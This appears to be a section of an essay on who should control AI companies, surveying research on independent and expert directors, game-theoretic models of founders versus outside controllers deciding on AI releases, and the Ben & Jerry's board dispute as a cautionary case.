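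Ravina and Sapienza found that independent directors made substantial extra profits when they bought shares. Executives at the same companies did better, but over most periods the difference was fairly small. Members of the audit committee, which oversees the accounts, earned more than other independent directors of the same company. This suggests that a director's access to information depends partly on their work for the board.

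But the gap between executives and independent directors was wider at companies with the weakest governance, which presumably need outside supervision most. The method detects only knowledge that helps a person predict the share price. A director might know that next quarter's sales will be excellent but not that an engineer has reported a dangerous fault.

### When companies had to add outside directors

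It is hard to tell whether outside directors improve a company's decisions, because companies usually choose their own boards. A company in trouble may appoint outsiders to reassure investors, and a simple comparison would then make the outsiders look responsible for the trouble. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) avoids much of this problem by using a change in American law.

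The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to have audit committees made up entirely of independent directors. New stock-exchange rules then required most of the board to be independent as well. Some companies already met these requirements and others had to add outsiders, so researchers could compare the two groups. Outsiders held a majority on about 76% of boards in 2000 and on 94% by 2005.

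An earlier draft, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007), sets out the theory behind the test. Let *C* be the cost to outsiders of becoming informed about a company. Let *V*ₒ(*C*) be the company's value when outsiders control the board, and *V*ᵢ(*C*) its value when insiders do. The benefit of outside control is the difference between them:

Δ(*C*) = *V*ₒ(*C*) − *V*ᵢ(*C*)

Outsiders are better at restraining selfish managers, so Δ is positive when information is easy to get. As *C* rises, outsiders make more mistakes and Δ falls. Δ reaches zero at a critical value *C*\*, above which insiders run the company better.

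Chief executives may also enjoy having a friendly board. If this is worth α to them, they will accept outside control only when Δ exceeds α. Some companies therefore keep insiders in control when outsiders would do better. A law that imposes outside control should help those companies but harm companies with information costs above *C*\*. Like Weiss, the model weighs managers' selfishness against outsiders' ignorance, but it measures the result in value to shareholders.

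Duchin and colleagues estimated how hard it was for outsiders to learn about a company by using the forecasts of stock-market analysts, who also study companies from outside. They assumed that learning was easier if many analysts followed the company, if their earnings forecasts were accurate, and if the analysts agreed with one another. The sample covered 2,897 companies between 1996 and 2005.

On average, adding outsiders neither helped nor harmed performance, but this average combined two opposite effects. The table gives the draft's estimates for increasing the share of outside directors by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between companies.

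| Measure of performance | Outsiders can learn about the company easily | Outsiders cannot learn about it easily |
|---|---|---|
| Profit as a percentage of assets | +1.6 percentage points | −2.2 percentage points |
| Market value relative to the book value of assets | +11% | −17.8% |

The published paper reports the same pattern. Companies also seem to have understood it. Those that outsiders found harder to learn about chose fewer outside directors, although the new rules weakened this tendency.

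This is the best evidence here for Weiss's view that good motives cannot make up for poor information. A startup building a new kind of AI system is probably hard for outsiders to understand. It has commercial reasons to keep its research secret, and if it is private, there may be no analysts following it.

But the outside directors in this study were supposed to serve shareholders, and the study measured profits and market value. A director who delayed a dangerous product would look ineffective by those measures even if the delay saved lives. The results support the idea that uninformed outsiders make costly mistakes, but they cannot show whether those mistakes would outweigh the harm that a controller with a duty to the public might prevent.

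Analysts' forecasts can also be wrong either because insiders know something the analysts don't or because the company's future is unpredictable to everyone. Duchin and colleagues distinguish between these and say they want to measure the first, but a large forecast error could result from either. The difference matters for AI because founders have an advantage only if they know something outsiders don't.

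### Financial experts on bank boards

Banks provide a better test of whether directors' expertise matters, because their products can be hard for outsiders to assess and the public may have to pay when a bank fails. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, many reformers blamed directors who did not understand what their banks were doing. Ferreira and colleagues recall that in 2007 the board of the investment bank Lehman Brothers included people with backgrounds in theatre, broadcasting and acting, but only one director who had worked in banking. Commentators made a similar complaint after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023.

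*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and performed worse during it. If ignorance was the problem, these banks should have been safer.

The details come from an earlier version, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2010), *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*. It covered between 193 and 322 banks a year from 2003 to 2008, all with assets of more than $1 billion. It counted directors as experts if they worked in finance, held a financial post at another kind of company, taught a subject such as economics or accounting, or invested professionally. By this broad definition, experts made up 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008. More than a fifth of the banks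 had none.

The banks' shares lost an average of 40% from January 2007 to December 2008. An increase of one standard deviation in the proportion of experts was associated with a further loss of about 5%. When the researchers adjusted for differences between banks, such as how much each had lent against property, the relationship disappeared for the whole sample but remained for the larger banks. Before the crisis, larger banks with more experts also had less capital to absorb losses and more volatile share prices, and their shareholders earned higher returns in 2006.

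Minton and colleagues offer an explanation based on the directors' incentives. The government insures deposits and may rescue a large bank in trouble, so shareholders do not bear the whole loss when a gamble fails. Directors who understand finance can see this, and may encourage managers to gamble. In the 2012 version, Minton, Taillard and Williamson say that the results did not come from powerful chief executives choosing experts who would approve whatever they wanted.

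If this explanation is right, expertise made directors better at pursuing shareholders' interests, which in this case meant taking more risk. The result is evidence against the idea that technical knowledge alone makes a company safer. Experts with a duty to the public might behave differently, since they would have reason to use the same knowledge to reduce risk.

The researchers are cautious about cause and effect, because banks inclined to take risks may have appointed experts to help manage them, and might have done even worse without them. Findings also differ between studies. Fernandes and Fich (2009) found that among 398 American banks, those whose outside directors had more financial experience performed better in the crisis, were less likely to fail, and received less money from the government's rescue fund.

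The studies may disagree partly because they define expertise differently. According to Minton and colleagues, Fernandes and Fich measured directors' average years of work in banking. Only 12% of the experts in Minton and colleagues' own study were commercial bankers, and the rest included accountants, professors and fund managers. Minton and colleagues also mention that the two studies chose different banks and accounted for different other factors.

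Two European studies fit the same pattern. Mateus, using data on 72 listed banks, reports that banks with more banking experts as supervisory directors did better in the crisis. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015) studied 200 German cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009 in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*. Banks with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk without performing better. Four studies with different methods are too few to settle the matter, but experience in the particular business may be more useful than a related qualification. If the same is true of AI, a controller who has tested large models might be more useful than one with a distinguished career in another part of computer science.

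The evidence on independence itself is also mixed. In the 2010 version of their study, Minton and colleagues found that banks with more independent directors had less volatile share prices. But these banks were also more likely to receive rescue money, which might mean they were weaker or only that the government viewed them favourably. Ferreira and colleagues cite research by Erkens, Hung and Matos in which financial companies with more independent boards suffered larger losses in the crisis, and Mateus found the same for European banks.

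Regulators may find it easier to require independence than to supply expertise. Ferreira and colleagues studied the careers of 32,054 directors at 1,589 listed banks between 2000 and 2020. The typical bank had seven outside directors, only one of whom had held a senior job at a bank. In 2020 the proportion with such experience was 17% at American banks and 24% elsewhere, despite the attention expertise had received since the financial crisis. Directors who had worked in banking sat on more boards than their colleagues, which suggests that demand for them exceeded supply.

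AI companies probably face a worse shortage. Banking is an old industry with many retired managers. Far fewer people have helped build the most advanced AI systems, and many of them still work for AI companies or own shares in them. A company that insists on both recent experience and no financial stake may find very few candidates.

### How much do founders know?

Weiss compares outsiders with founders who understand their technology well, and his argument is weaker where founders know less than he presumes.

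Independent controllers mainly know their product. Years spent making a system work do not teach a founder how criminals, schools or foreign governments will use it. A retired general may know more than any engineer about how a hostile state could use an AI model in an attack, and the founders depend on the general to tell them. Weiss allows for this by separating the two skills, but he describes only outsiders as lacking information, although for some risks it is the founders who lack it.

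Founders may also believe what they want to be true. Weiss treats conflicts of interest and mistakes as separate sources of harm, but a conflict of interest can lead to a mistake. A founder who hopes to release a product next month may accept a reassuring test result at once but ask for an alarming one to be repeated. They could then sincerely tell the board that the product is safe. Greater technical skill might not correct this bias, since a skilled person can also find more reasons to dismiss an unwelcome result.

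The banking crisis offers some indirect evidence that insiders can misjudge risks even when their own money is at stake. Ferreira and colleagues cite research by Fahlenbrach and Stulz, who found that banks whose chief executives owned large stakes did no better in the crisis than other banks, and perhaps worse. These executives had better access to information than any outside director and a strong personal reason to avoid a collapse. Many may have failed to see it coming, although they may also have taken a reasonable gamble and lost.

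Froneberg and colleagues suggest that overconfidence among entrepreneurs on the boards of German cooperative banks led to the extra risk there. This is their interpretation of the pattern, and the entrepreneurs they studied supervised someone else's business, so we can't assume that AI founders are equally overconfident. But people who start a company despite the high chance of failure probably aren't unusually pessimistic about their own products.

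The founders' advantage should also shrink as the company grows. Weiss himself expects it to be greatest before there is a product, when a few people are writing the first code. Once a laboratory employs large teams to train and test its models, no founder can follow all the work in detail. Founders then learn about a worrying test result as directors do, from a report that may have passed through several managers who each had a reason to make the result sound better. The staff who ran the test then have the most information.

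Even the staff may not understand the model well. In Weiss's missile example, the system chooses its targets by a method opaque to people, and he assumes that technical skill helps a director judge the danger. That skill would certainly help a director design tests and notice weaknesses. But engineers who know exactly how they trained a system may still not know why it makes a particular choice, or what it would do in an untested situation. If so, founders and outsiders share much of the same ignorance, and the founders' financial interest becomes a stronger reason not to let them decide.

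Founders who run a large laboratory still have one important advantage over its outside controllers. They can ask the person who ran a test what went wrong, order another test that afternoon, and decide who reports to the board. An outside controller with equal expertise usually has to wait for the next meeting and rely on what the executives present.

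## When does a neutral outsider decide better than an informed founder?

The founder's better information helps society only if the founder acts on it, and the prospect of profit may often give them a reason not to.

### Adding up the costs

In *Principal Costs*, Goshen and Squire (2016) argue that a company should divide control to minimize the total of conflict and competence costs, a rule Weiss adapts to AI. The total includes costs caused by both investors and managers, as well as the expense of preventing mistakes and misconduct. Giving investors more power reduces the damage managers can do, but increases the damage investors can do. The size of each effect differs between companies, so no single structure suits them all.

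In one of their examples, an investor called Don, who knows little about the stock market, hires an expert, Peggy, to choose his shares but keeps the right to fire her. If the shares do badly and Peggy tells him they will soon recover, Don can't judge whether she is right, so he might fire a good manager or keep a bad one. Peggy can foresee this, and may protect herself by buying shares that are easy to explain instead of better ones. Similarly, an AI founder who needs a less expert controller's approval could choose a safety method that the controller understands over one that works better.

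Goshen and Squire expect investors to make more mistakes when a company's technology is complex. They suggest this could explain why technology companies more often have share classes that keep founders in control.

They also advise lawmakers to presume that companies have chosen efficient structures, but only "in the absence of clear market failures". That condition matters for AI because founders and investors will look for the structure with the fewest drawbacks for themselves, which may not be the one with the fewest for the public. The public can still use the rule to judge who should be in control, but the company may not choose that person.

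### A hundred possible releases

An invented example shows how the rule works. A company could release 100 products, of which 80 would each bring society a net benefit of 10 and 20 would each do net harm of 60. Someone who always chose correctly would release only the 80 good products, for a total net benefit of 800.

The founder recognises every harmful product but still releases half of them for profit. An outsider has no financial interest but misjudges 20% of the good products and 20% of the harmful ones. In a third arrangement, the founder proposes products and the outsider can only veto them.

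| Who decides | Good products released | Harmful products released | Total value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 80 | 10 | 200 |
| Outsider | 64 | 4 | 400 |
| Founder proposes, outsider can veto | 64 | 2 | 520 |

The founder's conflict of interest lowers society's total by 600, and the outsider's mistakes lower it by 400, so the outsider is the better choice. If the outsider misjudges a share *e* of the products, the total under the outsider's control is 800 − 2,000*e*. This equals the founder's 200 when *e* is 30%, so an outsider who misjudges fewer than 30% of the products does better than a founder who understands them all.

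The veto does best because it uses both the founder's knowledge and the outsider's neutrality. The founder never proposes ten of the harmful products, so the outsider has no chance to approve them by mistake. The total is 800 − 1,400*e*, which is higher than under the outsider's full control at any error rate above zero, and higher than under the founder's control when that rate is below about 43%.

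An outsider with full control could do equally well by asking the founder for warnings and acting on them. But a founder who has lost control of the company may feel less responsible for giving warnings, whereas under a veto they only have to leave the product out of their proposals.

The figure of 520 is based on the assumption that the founder's harmful proposals are no harder to judge than other harmful products. If those proposals include all four products that the outsider would misjudge, the total falls to 400, the same as under full control. This could easily happen if founders persuade themselves that a product is safe when its dangers are hard to see.

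The example also assumes that the outsider can only approve or block products. An outsider with full control might order safety work that made a harmful product useful. If that work added more than 120 to the total, full control would be better than a veto.

A veto is less useful when harmful products are rare. Suppose only two of the 100 products are harmful, and the founder releases one of them. The founder's total is 920, and a veto with a 20% error rate lowers it to 772. The outsider blocks about 20 good products to prevent less than one harmful release on average. If each harmful product did 600 of damage instead of 60, the founder's total would be 380 and the veto would raise it to 664. The totals with and without the veto are equal when each harmful product does 245 of damage, about 25 times the benefit of a good product.

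### Asking a biased expert

So far the outsider has not asked the founder for advice. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents a standard economic model of an uninformed person consulting an expert with different aims. In the model, the expert reveals only a range in which the truth lies, even when they know it exactly.

Suppose the company must choose how capable a version of its new system to release. The best version for society is a number θ, which only the founder knows. The outsider knows only that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Society's loss is the square of the distance between θ and the version the company releases, so a version that is too weak is as bad for society as one that is too powerful by the same amount. The founder wants to release version θ + *b*, where *b* is the founder's bias.

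If the founder decides, the loss is always *b*², where *b* is the founder's bias. An outsider who decides without any information does best by choosing the midpoint, ½, which gives an average loss of 1/12. Society therefore does better with the founder in charge when *b*² is less than 1/12, or when *b* is below about 0.29.

This limit equals the uninformed outsider's typical error (the square root of the average squared error). An outsider who knows something about the product might reduce that error to 0.1, and would then decide better than any founder with a bias above 0.1. Choosing who should decide therefore requires evidence about both the founder's bias and the outsider's error, to establish which is larger.

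The outsider could instead ask the founder for θ and then decide. But if the outsider believed the founder's number, the founder would exaggerate θ by *b*. An outsider who expected this would subtract *b*, and the founder would then exaggerate more. Exact claims are therefore useless to the outsider, though a vague claim may still be credible.

Suppose the founder says only "low" or "high". The outsider takes "low" to mean that θ is between 0 and some boundary *x*, and chooses the middle of that range, *x*/2. For "high" the outsider chooses (1 + *x*)/2. A founder who knows that θ is exactly *x* must find the two choices equally good, so the founder's preferred version, *x* + *b*, must be halfway between them:

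*x* + *b* = ½[*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2], so *x* = ½ − 2*b*

The boundary is above zero only if *b* is less than 0.25. A founder with a larger bias would always say "high", so the outsider would learn nothing.

Even when advice is informative, society loses more than if the founder decided. With two messages, the average loss is *b*² + 1/48, compared with *b*² if the founder decides. Founders with a smaller bias can credibly use more messages. With *N* messages, the loss is 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3, which is greater than *b*² whenever *N* is at least 2. The table gives average losses for several levels of bias, assuming the most informative advice possible.

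| Founder's bias | Founder decides | Outsider decides with advice | Outsider decides without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.27 | 0.073 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.35 | 0.123 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) reaches the same conclusion in a more general model. Letting the informed person decide is better than asking them for advice, unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the uninformed person's uncertainty. A moderately biased founder distorts the decision slightly, but an outsider who tries to correct that distortion loses much of the founder's information.

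Dessein also finds cases in which an intermediary should decide. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* shows that the outsider can do better by keeping control if advice comes through an intermediary whose bias is opposite to the expert's. At an AI company, the intermediary might be a head of safety who is more cautious than society would want. The intermediary would need to learn what the founder knows, and the founder could make that difficult.

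### When the answer is yes or no

The decision to release a finished product is often closer to yes or no than to a choice along a scale. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) show in *Accept or Reject?* that a yes-or-no decision removes much of the founder's advantage. If the outsider has no information of their own, letting them decide on the founder's advice works as well as letting the founder decide when the founder's bias is small, and better when it is large.

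In the example of the 100 products, suppose the outsider cannot judge any of them but knows how often the founder recommends harmful ones. Without advice, the outsider would block everything, because the 100 products together are worth −400. The founder recommends 90 products that together are worth 200, so the outsider approves all 90, the same result as if the founder had decided. But if each harmful product did 100 of damage, the 90 recommended products would be worth −200, and the outsider would ignore the advice and block everything, for a total of 0.

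Garfagnini and colleagues also consider an outsider who has their own evidence about whether a project is good. In their model, such an outsider should hear the founder's advice and make the final decision. This works better than letting the founder decide the cases that the outsider finds unclear, provided the founder can say more than yes or no. It also works better than requiring both to vote for a release.

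Joint approval makes the founder less careful. The founder's vote matters only if the outsider also votes yes, and the outsider's approval is a sign that the product is good. The founder can therefore vote for products they would have thought too doubtful to release alone. If this led the founder in the earlier example to propose all 20 harmful products, the total under a veto would fall from 520 to 400.

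When the expert instead proposes one of many possible actions, Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually gives a worse result than full delegation unless the conflict of interest is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* disputes this, showing that a veto is better if it makes the expert abandon poor proposals they would otherwise have carried out, and if such proposals are likely enough.

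An AI founder might respond this way because preparing a release is expensive and a veto would waste the money. If the founder in the example dropped five of the ten harmful proposals for this reason, the outsider would mistakenly approve only one of the other five, and the total would rise to 580. A veto can therefore make founders more or less careful, depending on whether they fear a rejection or rely on the outsider to catch their mistakes.

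The default that follows a veto also matters. Garfagnini and colleagues cite work by Mylovanov showing that a veto can produce the best possible outcome if the default is well chosen. For an AI company, the default might be to keep selling the previous model, or to release the new one only to a small group of testers. A controller should find it easier to use a veto if the company can survive the result.

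### When each side knows something different

In the models above, the founder and the outsider are trying to learn the same thing. Garfagnini and colleagues describe a model by Harris and Raviv in which each has separate information, and the right decision depends on what both know. This model is closer to Weiss's distinction between technical skill and policy skill.

Suppose the best version to release is now the sum of two numbers. The founder knows the technical part, which is between 0 and 1, and the outsider knows the social part, which is between 0 and ½. If neither tells the other anything, the founder must guess the social part and has an average loss of *b*² + 1/48, while the outsider has an average loss of 1/12. The founder decides better only when *b* is below 0.25, compared with 0.29 when the outsider knew nothing. If the social part varied as much as the technical part, the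 outsider would decide better than a founder with any bias.

In a later model of company boards, Harris and Raviv find that shareholders sometimes do better when insiders control the board, even though insiders have their own interests. Adams and Ferreira reach a related conclusion in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), which assumes that a board both advises and supervises the chief executive. A chief executive who reveals more gets better advice but also closer supervision. Because independent boards supervise more strictly, the chief executive may tell them less, so a friendlier board can be better for shareholders.

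This argument is weaker for AI safety. It depends on the chief executive wanting the board's advice, and a founder who thinks the trustees have little to teach them lacks that reason to be open with even a friendly board. In addition, the benefit in both theories goes to shareholders, whereas the directors friendliest to an AI founder may be the least likely to object when the company profits from causing harm.

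Choosing a controller whose views are reasonably close to the staff's could still help. Arve and Honryo (2025), in *Delegation in Teams*, consider which member of an informed team should make a decision. Colleagues share more information with a decision-maker who has similar preferences, but if those preferences are biased, the decision will be too. An AI company's controllers might therefore learn more if researchers see them as sympathetic to the work, provided they remain willing to object to it.

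### When mistakes could be catastrophic

Severe harm strengthens the case against the founder. If each of the 20 harmful products did 600 of damage, the founder's total would be −5,200, and an outsider with full control would do better with any error rate below about 47%. As the damage grows, the benefits of good products hardly affect the total, so the better decision-maker is whoever releases fewer harmful products. The founder releases half of them, so the limit on the outsider's error rate approaches 50%.

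But neither would be good enough. With a 20% error rate, the outsider's total is −1,760 under full control and −560 with a veto, whereas blocking everything gives 0. An outsider who knew how often they were wrong would have to become much more cautious. Suppose they rejected anything doubtful, and so blocked 40% of the good products but missed only 5% of the harmful ones. With a veto, the total would be 180. This outsider makes more mistakes overall, but most are false alarms, which reduce the total far less than missed harmful products do.

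The biased-expert model changes in the same direction. Its losses are symmetric, which is unrealistic if a version that is too powerful could cause a disaster and one that is too weak would only disappoint users. The table shows what happens if overshooting does more harm than undershooting by the same amount, assuming that the founder still overshoots by *b* and the outsider has no information.

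| Cost of overshooting relative to undershooting | Version the outsider chooses | Founder is better if bias is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

When overshooting does 100 times as much harm, even a founder with a small bias does worse than an outsider who knows nothing and releases a very weak version. This result depends on the founder's bias staying the same as the danger increases. Founders who expected to suffer in a disaster themselves would probably become more careful, which would reduce the outsider's advantage.

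Greater uncertainty does not necessarily favor a neutral outsider. In *Communication in the Shadow of Catastrophe*, Deimen and Szalay (2024) study decisions in which the disagreement between the expert and the decision-maker grows without limit as the necessary response becomes larger. They find that spreading out the possible situations makes both advice and delegation work less well, but does not change which is better. AI's unpredictability alone is therefore not enough to justify an outsider. The argument is stronger if the worst outcomes would also do far more harm than excessive caution.

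### When the outsider can check the evidence

In the standard model, the founder can make any claim without penalty, and the outsider cannot check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. An AI founder might be able to withhold test results but not misreport them if an outside laboratory certified the results of each test.

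Suppose a safety test gives each product a score from 1 to 5, with every score equally common. The founder can hide the score but cannot fake it. An outsider who sees no score might at first assume the average, 3. Founders with a 4 or 5 would then show their scores, so the outsider should assume a hidden score is between 1 and 3, with an average of 2. Now a founder with a 3 has a reason to show it. The same reasoning applies to a 2, so the outsider can eventually treat any hidden score as a 1.

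Evidence of this kind favours outside control because it keeps the founder's knowledge available when the founder loses the final say. If it reduced the outsider's error rate in the 100-product example from 20% to 5%, the total would rise to 700 under full control and 730 with a veto.

The reasoning fails if the outsider does not know whether a score exists. A founder who expects a bad result may decide not to run the test, and can then truthfully say they have no evidence of danger. The outsider could refuse to approve any untested product, but would first have to know which test to ask for. For a new kind of AI system, the founder may be the only person who has thought of the right test.

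### When founders withhold information

Withheld information makes the outsider's decisions worse. If it raised the outsider's error rate to 35%, full outside control would yield 100, less than the founder's 200. A veto would yield 310 and still be the best arrangement.

But founders are unlikely to withhold information at random. Suppose the founder hides the danger of exactly the ten harmful products they want to release. The outsider approves all ten and still blocks 16 good products by mistake, so the total under a veto is only 40. The public would be better off without the veto, which now prevents no harm.

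A founder who hides dangers may also be more willing to cause them, so secrecy does not by itself justify leaving the founder in control. If this founder would release all 20 harmful products, the total under the founder's control would be −400. An outsider who was wrong 35% of the time would do much better. Withholding information therefore has two opposite effects on the comparison, and which is larger depends on whether the founder hides ordinary commercial plans or evidence of harm.

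An outsider who suspects that the founder is hiding something should block the founder's proposals until the founder provides reliable evidence, if approving them without it would do more harm than good on average. This gives founders a reason to be open, but only if they believe the outsider can bear the consequences of continuing to refuse.

### When the parties decide more than once

A founder who faces only one decision has no reason to protect their credibility. But over many releases, a founder whose reassurances prove false will find it harder to win the next approval. The outsider can also learn from experience. An outsider who began with a 35% error rate would at first do worse than the founder in the example, but would do better after reducing it to 20%.

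Both effects depend on the parties finding out who was right. If a chatbot is faulty and users complain, they will find out soon. But a founder can be wrong about the risk of a rare catastrophe for years, and their record will look excellent until the catastrophe happens. The outsider may become less cautious after seeing many warnings that no accident has confirmed. If the outsider blocks a product, the parties may never learn whether it would have done harm.

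Every decision in the models is also final, though a controller can often wait for more information. A company that holds back a system today can release it next year, but it can't always undo a release, for example after people have copied the system. Waiting turns some false alarms into delays, which are less harmful than losing a product completely.

Suppose a delay reduces the value of each good product from 10 to 9 but allows further tests that cut the outsider's error rate from 20% to 5%. If the outsider had a veto, the company would release 76 good products and, on average, half a harmful one, for a total value of 654, compared with 520 without the delay. If the delay reduced the value of each good product by more than about 2.8, perhaps because a rival launched first or the company was running out of cash, the outsider would do better to decide immediately.

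## What happened at other companies controlled for a purpose?

In most of these models, a product that the outsider blocks stays blocked, but the owners of a real company may find a way around the decision. The outsiders may also take up causes that nobody expected when the arrangement began. Both happened at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), presents the company as a warning to anyone who invests in OpenAI or Anthropic.

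### The "double trouble" thesis

Fried and Reiter argue that independent controllers can do too much as well as too little. Critics usually expect them to do too little, by giving way to the investors and founders whom the company needs. But little restrains controllers who choose badly, because investors can't dismiss them and nobody can write a precise reward for "benefiting society" into a contract.

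Fried and Reiter accept that controllers who cost investors money while advancing the mission may be doing their job. They call it "double trouble" when controllers harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what the controllers believe the mission requires. They argue that this happened at Ben & Jerry's and again at OpenAI in 2023. They know of only one other company, Anthropic, that has combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed controllers whose mission conflicts sharply with profit, and its investors have an override.

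Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. He does not name the dispute or the side that called him. The paper carefully documents its account with court filings from both sides, but its language is often closer to the owner's than to the directors'. For example, it calls the directors' central decision an "Israel boycott", while the company announced that it would end sales in the "Occupied Palestinian Territory".

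### The bargain of 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and mixed business with progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, which attracted buyers. The consumer-goods group Unilever bought it in 2000 for $326 million, according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*.

To win the deal, Unilever accepted a board on which independent directors held nine of the 11 seats and elected their own successors. Only a majority of the independent directors could request that one of them leave. Unilever filled the other two seats, appointed the chief executive, and kept control of finance and operations.

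The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way that a majority reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity. In effect, it had a veto over certain subjects, but the contract left their limits unclear. For instance, a licence to sell ice cream abroad is both a use of the brand and an operational decision.

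For two decades the board and Unilever kept their quarrels private, though the directors sometimes considered suing. The board says that in 2008 it objected to the closure of a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and Unilever agreed to keep it open. If that account is right, the board did what its supporters hoped it would, without a public fight.

### The decision of 2021

Since the late 1980s, a company owned by Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence. It also sold the ice cream in the West Bank and east Jerusalem, territories that Israel controls and the Palestinians seek. In July 2020 the board resolved to end sales in Israeli settlements there. A year later Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. It called sales in these territories "inconsistent with our values" (Ring, 2021).

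The announcement also promised that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added this against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC News that the statement did not reflect its position.

The directors' aim is still in dispute. Fried and Reiter infer that they meant to leave Israel altogether. Israeli law forbids a company to refuse sales because of location, so Zinger could not have stopped selling only in the West Bank, and the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, campaigned elsewhere on the conflict. But Human Rights Watch (2021), an advocacy group that supported the decision, reports that Mittal tied the announcement to the 2020 resolution, which covered only the settlements.

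The two sides also disagree about whether the board had the authority to make the decision. The directors said it fell within their responsibility for the mission. Fried and Reiter reply that the agreement tied the mission to the company's historical causes, such as sustainable farming and opposition to growth hormones in dairy cows, and that the company's articles called it "nonpartisan".

Supporters of the decision argued that business in the settlements contributes to violations of Palestinians' rights. Opponents saw it as part of a movement to boycott Israel, which the US State Department said "unfairly singles out Israel". More than 30 US states had laws against such boycotts, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Zinger sued, and so did some shareholders. The activist investor Nelson Peltz bought shares in Unilever and urged its chief executive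 to reverse the decision.

Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value within a short period, about 30 times what it had paid for Ben & Jerry's. The boycotts, lawsuits and divestments are well documented, but it is unclear how much of this loss they or the directors caused. Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and the headline of the news report that Fried and Reiter cite gives rising commodity prices as the cause. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive later announced his retirement, but the report they cite for this links it to a failed deal with the drug company GSK as well as to Peltz's arrival.

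### How the sales became permanent

In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by selling him the Israeli business. Unilever said the ice cream would be sold under its Hebrew and Arabic names throughout Israel and the West Bank. Zinger had needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew his licence, but as an owner he can sell the ice cream for as long as he likes. Fried and Reiter consider this the second half of the double trouble.

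The directors said that Unilever had acted without their consent and that nobody should confuse Zinger's products with Ben & Jerry's (Fortune, 2022). According to an update to the Ben & Jerry's (2021) announcement, the company has no stake in Zinger's business, which did not receive the English trademark. By this account, the directors failed to stop the sales, but their company no longer takes part in them.

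The board sued in July 2022 and settled in December. Unilever promised $5 million over two years to human-rights organisations that Mittal would select, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It also agreed to buy Palestinian almonds, and later set the amount at $2 million a year for at least ten years. Fried and Reiter count these payments as money extracted from investors, though the directors could fairly see them as a gain for their mission.

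Unilever refused Mittal's first choice of recipients, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again. Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in December 2025, and Fried and Reiter think it may have done so partly to escape the directors. It did not escape completely, because it kept 19.9% of Magnum, according to Marrow in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*.

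Magnum then set a nine-year term limit for board members and applied it retroactively, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also introduced a new code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign it. By January 2026, only the two company appointees were left on the board.

| Dispute | The directors' or foundation's account | Unilever's or Magnum's account |
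|---|---|---|
| The sale to Zinger | It took away the board's control of the brand | Financial and operational decisions belonged to Unilever |
| Statements on Gaza and President Trump | Unilever censored them | Unilever denies any censorship |
| Money for the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity | The owner withheld it to weaken the foundation's independence | The trustees resisted an audit, and Magnum remains willing to fund the foundation |
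| The directors' departure | Magnum wrongfully removed them | They no longer met the rules, which follow the merger agreement |

In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the board's ten claims and part of an eighth, as Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports. He held that the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors. They can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missing payments. The agreement entitles Ben & Jerry's to court orders against breaches, but the ruling seems to leave the decision to seek them largely to the company, and the owner appoints its chief executive.

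Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it planned to replace the foundation. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*, Wells-Spackman (2026) reports that Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement. According to *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026), the three have backgrounds in fields such as civil rights and environmental justice. The new board may therefore well support progressive causes, but it has less reason to feel secure if it opposes the owner.

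In September Magnum filed counterclaims accusing Mittal of abusive conduct, appointing friends to the board, and sending about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Her lawyer calls the accusations a campaign to intimidate her over her support for Palestinian rights, and says Unilever executives once dismissed the same allegations as slander. She is suing for defamation. Cohen and Greenfield have meanwhile discussed moving the brand into employee ownership, but Magnum told Reuters that the brand is not for sale, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand*.

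### Too much power or too little?

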